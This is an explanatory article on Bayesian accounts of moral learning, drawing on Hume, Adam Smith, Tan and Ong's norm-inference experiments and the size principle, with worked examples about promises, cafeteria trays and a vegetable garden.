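# Learning moral rules from other people's judgements by Bayesian inference

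## The problem of getting from particular verdicts to general rules

Researchers in moral learning study how people acquire their moral rules, and some of them treat this learning as statistical inference. A learner observes verdicts, which are judgements by particular people that particular acts were wrong, permissible or required. From these verdicts the learner infers moral rules, which are general statements that acts of some kind are wrong, permissible or required. The inference uses Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence comes in.

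*The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* (Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, 2018) gives "You should not have hit your brother" as typical of what children hear. The reprimand concerns a single act, but it fits rules against hitting brothers, hitting anybody, hurting people on purpose, letting people come to harm, and even making a noise while a parent is on the telephone. Adults seldom say which rule they mean, and when they do, their words tend to cover cases they would excuse. The child also has few such reprimands to compare and few people to hear them from.

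The philosopher David Hume described the general form of this problem in 1738. As Railton (2017) retells it in *Moral Learning*, experience is particular and fleeting, but the beliefs people draw from it are general and cover cases that have never occurred. This is true of beliefs about causes as well as beliefs about right and wrong. Hume's answer was that the mind extends a pattern to new cases by default and gradually gives it up where expectations fail. On Railton's reading, innate ideas would not solve the problem, since a person born with a rule would still have to work out which acts it covered.

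### Adam Smith on how rules form

Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759; sixth edition 1790) that people move from cases to rules in morality too. In his account (part III, chapter 4), some acts shock an observer, who then hears everybody around express the same detestation, takes this as a sign of having seen the acts in the proper light, and resolves never to do anything of the sort. "It is thus that the general rules of morality are formed," Smith concludes. A rule comes from finding that people approve or disapprove of "all actions of a certain kind, or circumstanced in a certain manner". Since a rule can specify circumstances, it can be much narrower than the name of an act alone would suggest.

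Smith argued that verdicts on particular cases come before general rules, using the example of a man who sees a murder for the first time in his life, in which the killer's victim is a friend who trusted him. The witness is horrified without needing to recall a rule against killing the innocent, and if he ever frames such a rule, he bases it on that horror. Smith thought that several eminent authors had mistaken rules for the source of such verdicts because people cite rules in general use to settle doubtful cases, much as a court does. He still thought settled rules were useful for restraining people. Someone in a rage may honestly think a bloody revenge fair, and a rule he framed when calmer, from watching others, can hold him back.

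Smith's learner therefore has two kinds of evidence, his own sentiments and other people's. Bayesian models of learning from verdicts mainly use the second kind. In these models, someone who felt nothing at the sight of a murder could still learn that the neighbours condemn it.

Smith thought we approve or disapprove of a man's conduct by imagining ourselves in his situation and asking whether we could share his motives. Thacher (2014), in *The Perception of Value*, contrasts this with emotional contagion, in which one person catches another's feeling. Sympathy in Smith's sense is a response more to a person's situation than to the feeling he shows, which is why people pity a man who has lost his reason even when he laughs and sings. The modern term is perspective-taking, which means working out how a situation looks to another person, including what that person knows, wants and feels.

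But standing in another's place can mean imagining how you would feel in their situation or imagining how they would feel in it. Herold (2014), in *Perspective Taking and Moral Evaluation*, borrows an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, in which a trumpeter's neighbour dislikes the sound. If the trumpeter imagines himself next door but still loving the trumpet, he finds nothing to complain about. He has to imagine being the neighbour and disliking the sound. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, finds both kinds of imagining in Smith, the first early in the book and the second in its last part. A learner who wants to know why a judge condemned an act needs to imagine how the judge would feel, since the verdict depends on the judge's own tastes and information.

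### The rules a group holds and the rules that are correct

A learner may want to know which rules a group holds or which rules are correct, and these are different questions. A visitor can learn that a village considers it wrong to eat before the elders do, and predict the villagers' verdicts very well, without believing that it is wrong. Smith made a similar distinction about praise. He wrote that people want to be praiseworthy as well as praised, and that praise based on ignorance gives little satisfaction. A woman who paints her face, for example, can take little pride in compliments on her complexion. Because actual bystanders may lack the facts or have a stake in the matter, Smith had people appeal instead to an impartial spectator, an imagined observer who knows the circumstances and has no connection with either side.

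Even this observer may leave a group's rules unchanged. Ben-Moshe distinguishes a local spectator, who applies a society's own standards fairly and with full knowledge of the facts, from a universal spectator, who can judge the standards themselves. In a slaveholding society, the local spectator might weigh the interests of everyone concerned but count only slaveholders as concerned. Smith's text has passages that fit either spectator, and Ben-Moshe proposes that the universal one develops from the local one.

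A verdict is evidence of what the person who gives it accepts, so Bayesian models of learning from verdicts apply directly to the rules a group holds. Inferring the correct rules requires a further premise about how well the group's verdicts track right and wrong, which good learning does not supply. Railton points out that a child learns from a skewed sample, the people of one family at one place in one society, and that children in low-status groups often pick up the prevailing stereotypes about their own group. The psychologist Joshua Greene (2017), replying to Railton, argues that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided intuitions.

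Railton uses "moral learning" in a more demanding sense, since learning something means getting it right in some way. To avoid choosing a moral theory, he sets criteria that rival theories share, including impartiality, consistency, independence from authority and a concern with harm and benefit. He gives the example of children who, from about the age of six, refuse meat although their families eat it, and who give the suffering of animals as their reason. They could not have arrived at that rule by tallying their families' verdicts. Learning from verdicts can therefore be only part of how people acquire their morality, though it may well be a large part.

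### Learning accounts between emotion and innate grammar

When cognitive scientists turned to morality in the 2000s, their leading explanations gave learning a small role. Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgements come from quick emotional reactions, which people justify afterwards. In his best-known example, a brother and sister sleep together once, with contraception and no ill effects, and most subjects condemn them even when they can't give a convincing reason. Joshua Greene compared two ways of stopping a runaway trolley, each of which kills one person and saves five. Most people accept diverting it with a switch but reject pushing a man off a footbridge into its path, and brain scans showed more activity in areas linked to emotion when subjects considered cases like the footbridge. John Mikhail and others drew instead on Noam Chomsky's linguistics and proposed an innate moral grammar,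 a set of unconscious principles about causation, intention and harm. They argued mainly that children get too little evidence to learn such principles. Young children already make subtle distinctions, such as between harming someone as a means and harming someone as a side effect, yet the feedback they get is about single acts.

Proponents of learning accounts accept this description of the evidence but reject the conclusion. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, offers a Bayesian alternative to explanations based on emotion or innate grammar. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane take the work to suggest that a few highly specific reprimands may be enough for a learner with general-purpose abilities to acquire moral rules. Railton's overview makes a broader case for learning. By eight months, infants track the conditional probabilities in overheard speech closely enough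 to find word boundaries. On his reading of recent neuroscience, the emotional system learns about values and risks in some detail rather than behaving like a set of fixed alarms. Even a child with an innate grammar would need general powers of learning to recognise a harm or an intention.

None of this establishes that moral learning is Bayesian. Railton also draws on reinforcement learning, in which a person who has often seen shoving end badly comes to attach a negative value to it without forming a rule. Much of his evidence from infants concerns how they learn about speech, causes and other people's goals, rather than rules against kinds of act. Learning accounts also still leave something innate, because any learner has to begin with some expectations, which Bayes' theorem represents as prior probabilities.

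### Bayes' theorem and a broken promise

Suppose a newcomer to a group wonders whether its members hold the rule "breaking a promise is wrong". She has no evidence either way, so she gives this a probability of 0.5. She then sees a man break a promise and hears a bystander condemn him. She estimates that a bystander would condemn him with probability 0.9 if the group held the rule, and 0.2 if it did not, since people also complain out of bad temper or because of their own principles.

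Bayes' theorem, in words, runs as follows. To find the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence, take its probability beforehand, multiply by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divide by the probability of the evidence overall. With R for "the group holds the rule", C for "the bystander condemns the act" and an upright bar for "given", the formula is:

P(R | C) = P(C | R) × P(R) ÷ [P(C | R) × P(R) + P(C | not R) × P(not R)]

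In the newcomer's case:

P(R | C) = 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82

Counting gives the same answer. Of a hundred such groups, fifty hold the rule, and the bystander condemns the act in forty-five of them. He also condemns it in ten of the fifty groups that do not hold the rule. So forty-five of the fifty-five condemnations come from groups that hold the rule.

The 0.5 is the prior, the probability of a candidate rule before a piece of evidence, and the 0.82 is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The 0.9 and the 0.2 are likelihoods, the probabilities of the observed verdict under each candidate rule. Dividing 0.9 by 0.2 gives the likelihood ratio, 4.5, which is how many times more probable the verdict is under one candidate than under the other. A quicker way to update is to multiply the prior odds by this ratio, so even odds of 1 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, which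 is the same as a probability of 0.82.

If a second bystander condemns the same act, the newcomer uses 0.82 as the new prior. The odds rise to 4.5 × 4.5, or 20.25 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.95. This holds only if the two verdicts are conditionally independent, meaning that for someone who already knew whether the group holds the rule, hearing one verdict would not help predict the other. If the second bystander is merely repeating the first, his verdict adds no evidence, and the newcomer should stay at 0.82.

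The prior matters a good deal while verdicts are few. If the newcomer had started at 0.1, two condemnations would have raised her probability only to 0.69. Tolerant verdicts count too, and in this example each one shifts the odds more than a condemnation does. A bystander who sees the broken promise lets it pass with probability 0.1 if the group holds the rule and 0.8 if it does not, so his tolerance divides the odds by eight. The newcomer started at 0.5, so his tolerance after the two condemnations would lower her probability from 0.95 to 0.72.

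So far the newcomer has chosen only between a rule and no rule. A realistic hypothesis space, the set of candidates a learner chooses among, holds many overlapping rules. Suppose she divides the initial probability of 0.5 that she gave to a rule equally between "breaking a promise is wrong" and "breaking a promise to a friend is wrong", and then sees a bystander condemn somebody for breaking a promise to a friend. The condemnation is equally likely under either rule, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and each now has a probability of 0.41. She has learned that the group probably has some rule about promises, but nothing about how far it extends. To learn that, she needs a different case, such as a broken promise to a stranger. A bystander would condemn this with probability 0.9 under the wide rule and 0.2 under the narrow one. If one does, the probability of the wide rule rises to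 0.76 and that of the narrow rule falls to 0.17.

Estimating the likelihoods is harder than doing the arithmetic, because the newcomer has to guess how a bystander would react, and that depends on what he could see and what he knew. If he never heard the promise, he will probably say nothing, whatever rule his group holds. His silence is then equally likely under each rule, so it doesn't change her beliefs about which one the group holds.

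## Reading a verdict from the judge's point of view

The newcomer has to work out what a bystander heard before she can infer anything from his silence. Every likelihood in her calculation depends on taking the perspective of the judge, the person who gives the verdict. She has to imagine the judge's situation once with the rule in force and once without it.

For this she has to reconstruct what the judge believed had happened, what he thought the promise-breaker knew and intended, and what he himself stood to gain or lose. She also has to estimate what he would have said if there were no rule, which is easy to forget. A learner who finds that a condemnation fits a rule has estimated only the 0.9, the probability of the condemnation given the rule. If the judge would have been just as likely to complain without the rule, his condemnation is no evidence for it.

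### Judges with something at stake

Suppose the bystander lost money through the broken promise. He would condemn the act with probability 0.9 if the group held the rule, as before. But people who have lost money tend to complain anyway, so the newcomer puts the probability of a condemnation without the rule at 0.7 instead of 0.2. Starting again from 0.5:

P(R | C) = 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.56

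A bystander with nothing at stake brought her probability that the group holds the rule to 0.82. The man who lost money may be sincere, and his group may really hold the rule, but his verdict is weak evidence because she would have expected him to say nearly the same thing whether or not the group held it.

A condemnation is stronger evidence of a moral rule when the judge has a reason to keep quiet. If a man profited from the breach, or his brother committed it, and he condemns it anyway, the rule is a likely explanation. The table gives illustrative figures for four bystanders who each condemn the same broken promise.

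| Bystander | Probability of condemning if the group holds the rule | Probability of condemning if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Newcomer's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Lost money by the breach | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| Profited from the breach | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Is the promise-breaker's brother | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.91 |

The silence of the man who profited is correspondingly weak evidence. It would lower the newcomer's probability from 0.5 to 0.30, whereas a disinterested bystander's silence would lower it to 0.11.

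Often she does not know whether the judge had anything at stake. She can then average over the situations he might be in, weighting each by its probability. With s for a possible situation, and assuming that the situation does not itself depend on the rule:

P(C | R) = the sum, over every s, of P(C | R, s) × P(s)

If there is an even chance that the bystander lost money, the probability of a condemnation without the rule is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, and the posterior probability of the rule is 0.67. Because people who have lost money condemn more often, she also raises her probability that he lost some from 0.5 to 0.59.

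### Judges who saw a different act

Now suppose the man broke his promise because he stopped to help an injured person, and the newcomer knows this. She already assumes the group has some rule about promises, and she wonders whether it is strict ("breaking a promise is wrong, whatever the reason") or qualified ("breaking a promise is wrong, unless it is done to help someone who is hurt"). A bystander condemns the man.

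If the bystander knew about the injured person, he would condemn the man with probability 0.9 under the strict rule and 0.2 under the qualified one, so his condemnation raises the newcomer's probability for the strict rule from 0.5 to 0.82. If he did not know, he was judging a man who, as far as he could tell, had simply failed to turn up. He would condemn that with probability 0.9 under either rule, so the newcomer's probability should stay at 0.5.

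When the learner cannot tell whether the judge knew about the injured person and thinks both equally likely, her probability for the strict rule reaches 0.62. The condemnation also lowers her probability that he knew from 0.5 to 0.38. She could tell him about the injured person. If he then withdraws the condemnation, she has a new verdict on what the man really did.

A verdict from a judge who is mistaken about the facts can still be good evidence about the act the judge thought he saw. Suppose a bystander condemns a man for missing a meeting with a friend, unaware that an hour earlier the friend had released him from his promise to come. The man broke no promise, but the bystander thought he had, so the verdict supports a rule against breaking promises as strongly as it would if the man had broken one.

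The newcomer may also be the one who lacks the facts. If she hasn't heard about the injured person and sees a well-informed bystander let the breach pass, she will take his tolerance as evidence that the group has no rule about promises, and divide the odds of such a rule by eight. But he may hold the rule firmly and be excusing this breach for a reason she doesn't know.

### Bayesian theory of mind

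Theory of mind is people's ability to work out what others believe and want. Bayesian theory of mind is a family of models that treat this ability as probabilistic inference. The observer has a rough idea of how people choose, and reasons backwards from a choice to the beliefs and desires that would have led to it. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) summarises the method. Planning goes from a goal to an action, and inverse planning goes from the action back to the goal. The observer estimates the likelihood of an action by imagining the agent's planning, assuming that the better an action is for the agent, the more probable it is. The newcomer reasons in the same way from a verdict to the judge's rule and interests.

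The models have to allow for people sometimes choosing badly. Earlier models assumed an agent who tends to pick rewarding actions, with some random error. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds agents who mistake their own goals, plan with limited resources or make errors in carrying out a plan. A judge can also make mistakes, such as condemning something in a moment of irritation that he would not condemn on reflection.

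The relationship between the people involved also matters. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), observers (481 in one study and 237 in another) read about people sharing food. When two people had bitten from the same burrito, observers were more likely to conclude that utensils were far away if the relationship was formal. Sharing a burrito is awkward between people on formal terms, so something must have made using utensils harder. Condemning one's own brother needs a similar explanation, which is why it counts for so much in the table above.

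### Separating norms from desires

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, applied this approach to rules. They imagine a visitor to a cafeteria abroad who sees somebody carry a tray across the room to a return station. The person may like returning trays, or there may be a norm of doing so. Tan and Ong propose that people think of norms as shared by everyone in a setting and of desires as belonging to individuals. An observer can then use several people's behavior to infer a single norm, but has to infer each person's desires separately.

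The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability for each combination of its causes' values. It has five variables, each with two values. N is whether the norm exists. D1 is whether an actor wants to do something, and A1 is whether the actor does it. D2 is whether a judge wants the outcome the norm would secure, and A2 is whether the judge objects when the actor breaks the norm.

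Tan and Ong compared three models of how norms and desires cause people's actions. In the fully connected model, the norm affects both desires and actions, and desires also affect actions. The joint-effect model leaves out the norm's influence on desires, so duty and desire are separate causes of action, roughly as in Kant. In the desire-mediation model, which Tan and Ong associate with Hume, a norm changes actions only by changing desires. They also tested two reduced models, one without the norm and one without desires.

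In the fully connected model, the probability that the judge objects if the norm exists is:

P(A2 | N) = P(A2 | D2, N) × P(D2 | N) + P(A2 | not D2, N) × P(not D2 | N)

Some made-up numbers show how this works. Casey has just watched Bailey leave a tray on the table. If there is a norm, Casey wants the tray returned with probability 0.8, and he objects with probability 0.7 if he wants it returned and 0.2 if he doesn't. If there is no norm, he wants it returned with probability 0.3, and he objects with probability 0.4 if he wants it returned and 0.05 if he doesn't. His objection then has a probability of 0.60 with the norm and about 0.16 without it, so the likelihood ratio is 3.9. But if Casey clears the tables, and that alone makes him want the tray back whether or not there is a norm, the ratio is only 0.7 to 0.4, or 1.75. Casey's job weakens his objection as evidence for the norm, just as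 the lost money weakened the bystander's.

Bailey, Casey and the tray come from the first of Tan and Ong's two scenarios, which concerns an obligation. In the second, which concerns a prohibition, Avery drops a piece of crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy, who sees this, either asks Avery to pick it up or says nothing. Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant went through both scenarios and answered one of five randomly assigned sets of questions in each.

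Four of the sets covered the inputs to the calculation, such as how likely a norm was to begin with, or how likely Casey was to speak up if he wanted the tray returned and there was no norm. The fifth covered conclusions, such as how likely the norm was once Casey had spoken up. Tan and Ong combined the inputs using Bayes' theorem and compared the results with the average conclusions of the fifth group, which had 49 members for the trays and 51 for the litter. This is a fair test of the theory because the likelihoods came from people's answers and the conclusions came from a different group.

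As the models predicted, people thought the norm less likely after seeing the actor ignore it, and more likely again after seeing the judge object. The correlations between each model's predictions and people's average answers were as follows.

| Model | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
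| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model. It has the highest average of the three main models (0.939, against 0.931 and 0.905), and the inputs participants supplied also support it. Participants thought that a norm changes what people want, and that it changes what they do even when their desires stay the same. The desire-mediation model was wrong about littering because it attributed Avery's behaviour mainly to a desire to litter, and so gave the norm too high a probability after Avery had broken it.

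The results for the tray scenario are much less clear. Both simpler models fitted better than the fully connected one, and a model with no norm did equally well. Tan and Ong conclude that accurate inferences need both norms and desires, but only the littering results really support this. To explain the tray results, they suggest that participants' assumptions varied too much for the averages to distinguish the models. Many participants were also sure from the start that the norm existed, so they had little to learn. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a setting so unfamiliar that nobody knows what to expect. A high correlation across a few averages also can't establish that any individual reasons this way.

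### What a punishment reveals about the punisher

Casey has one simple desire, while an authority that punishes people may have several motives at once. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) studied what observers infer from punishment. Participants read about authorities in hypothetical societies. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, they rated how wrong the act was, how much the authority cared about justice, how selfish it was, and how biased it was for or against the person concerned, both before and after learning of the punishment. The paper's preprint describes three preregistered experiments with 1,254 participants, and a Bayesian model based on inverse planning that reproduced the participants' inferences.

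Radkani and colleagues found that observers who reasoned sensibly from different prior beliefs could interpret the same punishment in opposite ways. Something similar can happen in the promise example. Two newcomers might both give the rule a probability of 0.5, but one thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the bystander lost money, while the other thinks there is a 0.9 chance. After hearing him condemn the breach, the first raises the probability of the rule to 0.78 and the second to 0.58. The same evidence has led them to disagree about the rule, though neither has made a mistake.

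In the experiments, people who scored differently on a measure of authoritarianism also had different prior beliefs about authorities, and interpreted punishments in line with those beliefs. This is only a correlation, and an earlier study with the same main title, *What people learn from punishment*, is better evidence that the prior beliefs themselves matter, because the researchers manipulated them experimentally, using unfamiliar societies.

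### Judging by what one would have done oneself

Bayesian theory of mind does not specify how a judge reaches a verdict. *How Likely Is it that I Would Act the Same Way* (*Cognitive Science*, 2024) proposes an answer close to Adam Smith's. People who see somebody steal think of circumstances in which they would steal too, such as having a hungry family, and estimate how likely it is that any of these apply. The more likely it seems that they would have done the same, the more favourably they judge the act. The paper formalises this as a Bayesian model and tests it in four studies. The 601 participants judged either fictional moral stories or behaviour in economic games. The model predicted their judgements under uncertainty better than theories based on social norms or on perceived harm and utility.

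One way to formalise the idea is to multiply the probability of each context the agent might have been in by the probability that the judge would have done the same in it, and add up the results. Suppose a bystander would break a promise with probability 0.9 if someone injured needed his help and 0.1 if something better came up. Knowing only that a man failed to appear as promised, the bystander gives an emergency a probability of 0.1. The chance that he would have done the same is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so he will probably condemn the man. If he then notices blood on the man's sleeve and raises the probability of an emergency to 0.7, the chance that he would have done the same rises to 0.66, and he will probably excuse the man.

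The model describes how a judge produces a verdict, and the newcomer has to run it in reverse to infer what sort of judge would have given the verdict she hears. Suppose she compares the lenient bystander just described with a strict one, who would break a promise with probability 0.1 whatever the reason. She assumes that each condemns the man with a probability of one minus the chance that the bystander himself would have broken the promise. If the bystander has seen the blood, the strict one condemns with probability 0.9 and the lenient one with probability 0.34, so a condemnation raises the probability that he is strict from 0.5 to 0.73. If he has not seen it, the figures are 0.9 and 0.82, and the probability rises only to 0.52. To interpret the verdict, she therefore needs to know what was on the man's sleeve and whether the bystander noticed it.

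In this way she learns how the judge himself would act, which can differ from the rule he accepts. Plenty of people would lie to keep their jobs even though they think it wrong. Many would not run into a burning house to save a stranger, but admire those who do. The model's success in the four studies suggests that what people would do usually matches the rules they accept closely enough to predict verdicts. But a learner who wants to know the group's rules has to take a further step, because those rules are only one influence on what a member would do.

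### When the judge is unlike the learner

The newcomer needs to estimate how someone else would react, and the obvious guide is her own reaction. This works well as long as the two of them are alike. Suppose she takes financial losses calmly and assumes that others do too. She will give the man who lost money a 0.2 chance of complaining if there were no rule, when the true figure for him is 0.7. His condemnation will then bring her probability that the rule exists to 0.82 instead of 0.56. Further verdicts increase the error. If he condemns three separate breaches, each of which cost him money, she will be 99 per cent sure of the rule when she should be 68 per cent sure.

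Some evidence suggests that people use themselves as a reference when predicting others, but not when the difference is large. *New publication in iScience* (Turhan, 2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers shifted participants' own attitudes to risk and studied how they predicted other people's choices. Participants made these predictions with the same system they used for their own decisions, except when predicting people with very strong risk preferences. Moral verdicts may work differently, because a learner can easily see that somebody is a reckless gambler but may not notice an unfamiliar sense of honour until it produces a surprising verdict.

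Like the trumpeter in Hare's example, the newcomer has to set aside her own tastes. Watching how the bystander behaves when no promise is involved helps her do this. If he also complains loudly about losing at cards to an honest opponent, she has a direct estimate of how often he complains when no moral rule is at stake, and no longer needs to rely on her own temperament.

### Whether judges take intentions into account

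So far the newcomer has assumed that a judge who knows what the agent intended will use that knowledge. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that judges' use of it varies a good deal, partly with the kind of verdict. In Fiery Cushman's experiments, how wrong people judged an act to be depended mainly on how far the agent wanted and expected to cause harm, whether or not harm followed. Blame and punishment depended much more on results. The same recklessness attracts harsher blame when it does serious damage, partly because observers infer greater carelessness from the damage. Observers also impose stiffer penalties for worse outcomes even when they see the carelessness as equal. "That was wrong" and "he should pay for it" therefore give the newcomer different evidence, even when the same judge says both about the same act.

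Suppose a man misses an appointment because his train broke down, and a bystander who knows this condemns him. The newcomer is comparing two rules, "breaking a promise on purpose is wrong" and "failing to do what one promised is wrong, whatever the cause", and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. If the bystander gives full weight to intentions, he would condemn the man with probability 0.2 under the first rule and 0.9 under the second, so the newcomer's probability for the second rule rises to 0.82. If the bystander reacts mainly to the outcome, he might condemn the man with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2 under the first rule, and the newcomer's probability for the second rule rises only to 0.60.

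Judges go by outcomes more when they are distracted or short of time. In the studies that Kupfer and colleagues describe, people under mental load could still tell an accident from a deliberate harm, but they judged the accident more harshly than they otherwise would. The newcomer therefore needs to check more than whether the judge knew the facts. In the theoretical model in *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026), judges who share the same values can still disagree because they give their limited attention to different parts of a problem. A learner who attributed every such disagreement to different rules would infer more rules than there are.

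Verdicts also vary with the judge's age. Children of about three tend to blame accidental and deliberate harm equally. By four or five they are less likely to call an accident naughty, but until about seven they still decide on punishment by the outcome. From about sixty, people judge accidents more harshly again. Kupfer and colleagues doubt that this is always a failure to understand intentions, since both young children and older adults may think that people ought to take more care. If so, a verdict that appears to ignore the agent's state of mind may rest on a rule against carelessness.

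Who the agent is also affects how much an excuse reduces blame. In one American study, when strong partisans learned that a violation had been accidental or had a good reason, they reduced their blame less for a political opponent than for someone on their own side. People are also more lenient towards relatives and friends than towards strangers. Kupfer and colleagues think this is partly because observers look harder for innocent explanations when they care about the wrongdoer, but they note that few studies have tested this directly.

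A legal penalty doesn't always show how blameworthy people think an act is. Criminal courts usually have to establish what the accused intended or foresaw, and intentional wrongs receive heavier sentences than reckless ones. Under strict liability, however, a court can convict without proof of a guilty mind. Some scholars justify this for traffic and building offences by arguing that proving intent would cost too much when the fines are small. A newcomer who saw drivers fined for honest mistakes could not conclude that the community thinks honest mistakes are as bad as deliberate violations.

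Kupfer and colleagues explain the whole pattern by costs and benefits. People look into intentions when accuracy is worth the effort, for instance when choosing whom to trust, and judge by outcomes when deterrence matters more or intentions are hard to establish. This account fits many findings, but it could fit almost any finding unless researchers measure the costs and benefits in advance. Most of the experiments also used simple stories with plainly stated intentions. Intentions are harder to make out in ordinary life, so judges may rely on them even less there.

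A learner also can't safely assign a whole society to one type of judge. One cross-cultural study found that people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies did, but in every society, how much intentions mattered also varied with the scenario. Studies that gave participants the same information about intentions for disgusting and harmful acts found that it mattered equally for both, although earlier studies had suggested that people largely ignore intentions when they judge disgusting acts.

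## How a few condemned acts can fix the scope of a rule

When the newcomer first wondered whom a rule about promises covered, she heard a bystander condemn a promise broken to a friend and learned nothing about strangers. By the same calculation, a hundred such condemnations would have taught her nothing about strangers either. Most people would find that hard to accept, because if the victims in all hundred cases were friends, they would start to think the rule covered only promises to friends.

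Whether they would be right depends on how they came across the hundred cases. Psychologists who model the learning of rules often assume that examples come at random from the cases the rule covers. If so, a narrower rule that fits the examples gains probability over a wider one. Psychologists call this the size principle.

### Four condemnations in a vegetable garden

Suppose the newcomer's group shares a vegetable garden, and she is sure the group has some rule about harm to the plants. One candidate is an act-based rule, Nichols's term in *Rational rules* for a rule that prohibits producing certain consequences but not allowing them to occur or persist. Here it covers four kinds of case: trampling the plants, pulling them up, cutting them down and pouring salt water on them. The other candidate is a consequence-based rule, which prohibits the outcome whether one brings it about or lets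 it happen. It covers the same four kinds of case and four more: letting a goat eat the plants, letting them dry out, leaving them uncovered in a frost and leaving the slugs on them.

The newcomer then learns of four condemnations, one for each of the four acts. She assumes that each example was equally likely to be any of the cases the rule covers, and that one example has no effect on the next. If a rule covers four kinds of case, each has a probability of 1/4 of turning up as a given example. If it covers eight, each has a probability of 1/8. The probabilities of independent examples multiply, so for n examples:

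P(examples | rule) = (1/size)^n if the rule covers all of them, and 0 if it leaves any of them out

The four condemnations have a probability of (1/4)^4, or 1 in 256, under the act-based rule and (1/8)^4, or 1 in 4,096, under the consequence-based rule. The likelihood ratio is therefore 16 to 1 in favour of the act-based rule. If the newcomer began by thinking the two rules equally probable, her probability for the act-based rule rises to 16/17, or 0.94. If she began by thinking the consequence-based rule three times as probable, the odds become 16 to 3 and her probability rises to 0.84.

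Under the consequence-based rule, half of the examples should involve somebody letting the plants come to harm, so the chance that all four would be acts is one in sixteen. Each further condemned act doubles the ratio in favour of the act-based rule. But a single condemnation of a man who let a goat in would have a probability of 0 under the act-based rule, and would rule it out unless the newcomer allowed for mistakes by the judge.

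*When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020) retells a dice example that Nichols and colleagues use to illustrate the principle. Somebody rolls a die eight times and gets 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 1. The die might have four sides or ten, and either could produce this sequence. But each roll is 2.5 times as likely with the four-sided die, so the whole sequence is about 1,500 times as likely.

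Researchers have also used the principle to explain how children learn words. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, describes a study by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum in which three- and four-year-olds who heard an unfamiliar word applied to one Dalmatian extended it to dogs in general, while those who heard it applied to three Dalmatians used it only for Dalmatians. An example with invented numbers shows how a prior can produce this pattern. Suppose one dog in twenty is a Dalmatian, and a child initially thinks a new word is a hundred times more likely to mean "dog" than "Dalmatian". Hearing the word applied to one Dalmatian favours the narrow meaning by 20 to 1, which still leaves "dog" ahead by 5 to 1. Hearing it applied to three favours the narrow meaning by 8,000 to 1, which puts "Dalmatian" ahead by 80 to 1.

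The dogs also show that a rule's size should depend on how common its cases are. The newcomer counted eight kinds of harm to plants as if they were equally common. If she had counted the four kinds of neglect as one, the consequence-based rule would have covered five kinds of case instead of eight, and the ratio would have fallen from 16 to 2.4. A safer measure is a, the share of examples that would be acts if the consequence-based rule were in force. Then n condemned acts favour the act-based rule by (1/a)^n. If a is one half, four condemned acts give 16 to 1, as before. If people trample plants all the time and goats seldom get in, a might be nine tenths. Four condemned acts then favour the act-based rule by only 1.5 to 1, and the newcomer's probability for that rule rises from 0.5 to 0.60.

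### Why a rule might cover doing but not allowing

Nichols and colleagues use the size principle to explain why so much of ordinary morality is act-based. They claim that children could use thin and ambiguous evidence to infer rules narrower than utilitarian ones, which would tell people to minimise bad outcomes however they come about. May (2023), in his *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the example of promises. A child who hears that she must not break her promises could conclude that she should minimise the total number of broken promises, including other people's. But her own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises, so if every reprimand she hears is for breaking one's own promise, the size principle favours the narrower rule.

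The same reasoning applies to the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm. In May's example, a pupil might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm and make the classmate cry as a side effect. A rule against intending such harm covers fewer cases than a rule against knowingly causing it. A learner who has seen only intended harm condemned should therefore lean towards the narrower rule. Defenders of an innate moral grammar had relied on this distinction.

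The argument depends on children hearing mostly about acts, and there is evidence that they do. According to May, Nichols relies on everyday experience and a collection of recorded conversations with children, which suggest that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. An analysis by Jennifer Wright and Karen Bartsch, cited in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023), found that parents seldom give young children explicit instruction about moral rules, and that when they do, it is usually an injunction such as "no!" or "don't!".

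Lopez suggests that children also see adults treat acts and omissions differently. A parent may scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for failing to share his own. This evidence is a little awkward for the size principle, because the parent did scold him for not sharing. If the rule is "don't upset other children", the milder scolding shows that it covers omissions too. The child can learn from the difference in harshness that acts are worse than omissions, but this is a fact about the weight of a consideration and doesn't settle the scope of the rule.

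*Learning social rules* (2016), a commentary on the paper by Nichols and colleagues, describes the experiments, which used rules that were new to the participants. Participants saw sample violations in which somebody did something that caused a particular outcome, and then judged further cases. They applied the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to people who had failed to do something that would have prevented the outcome. They applied a rule to such omissions only when the samples included omissions.

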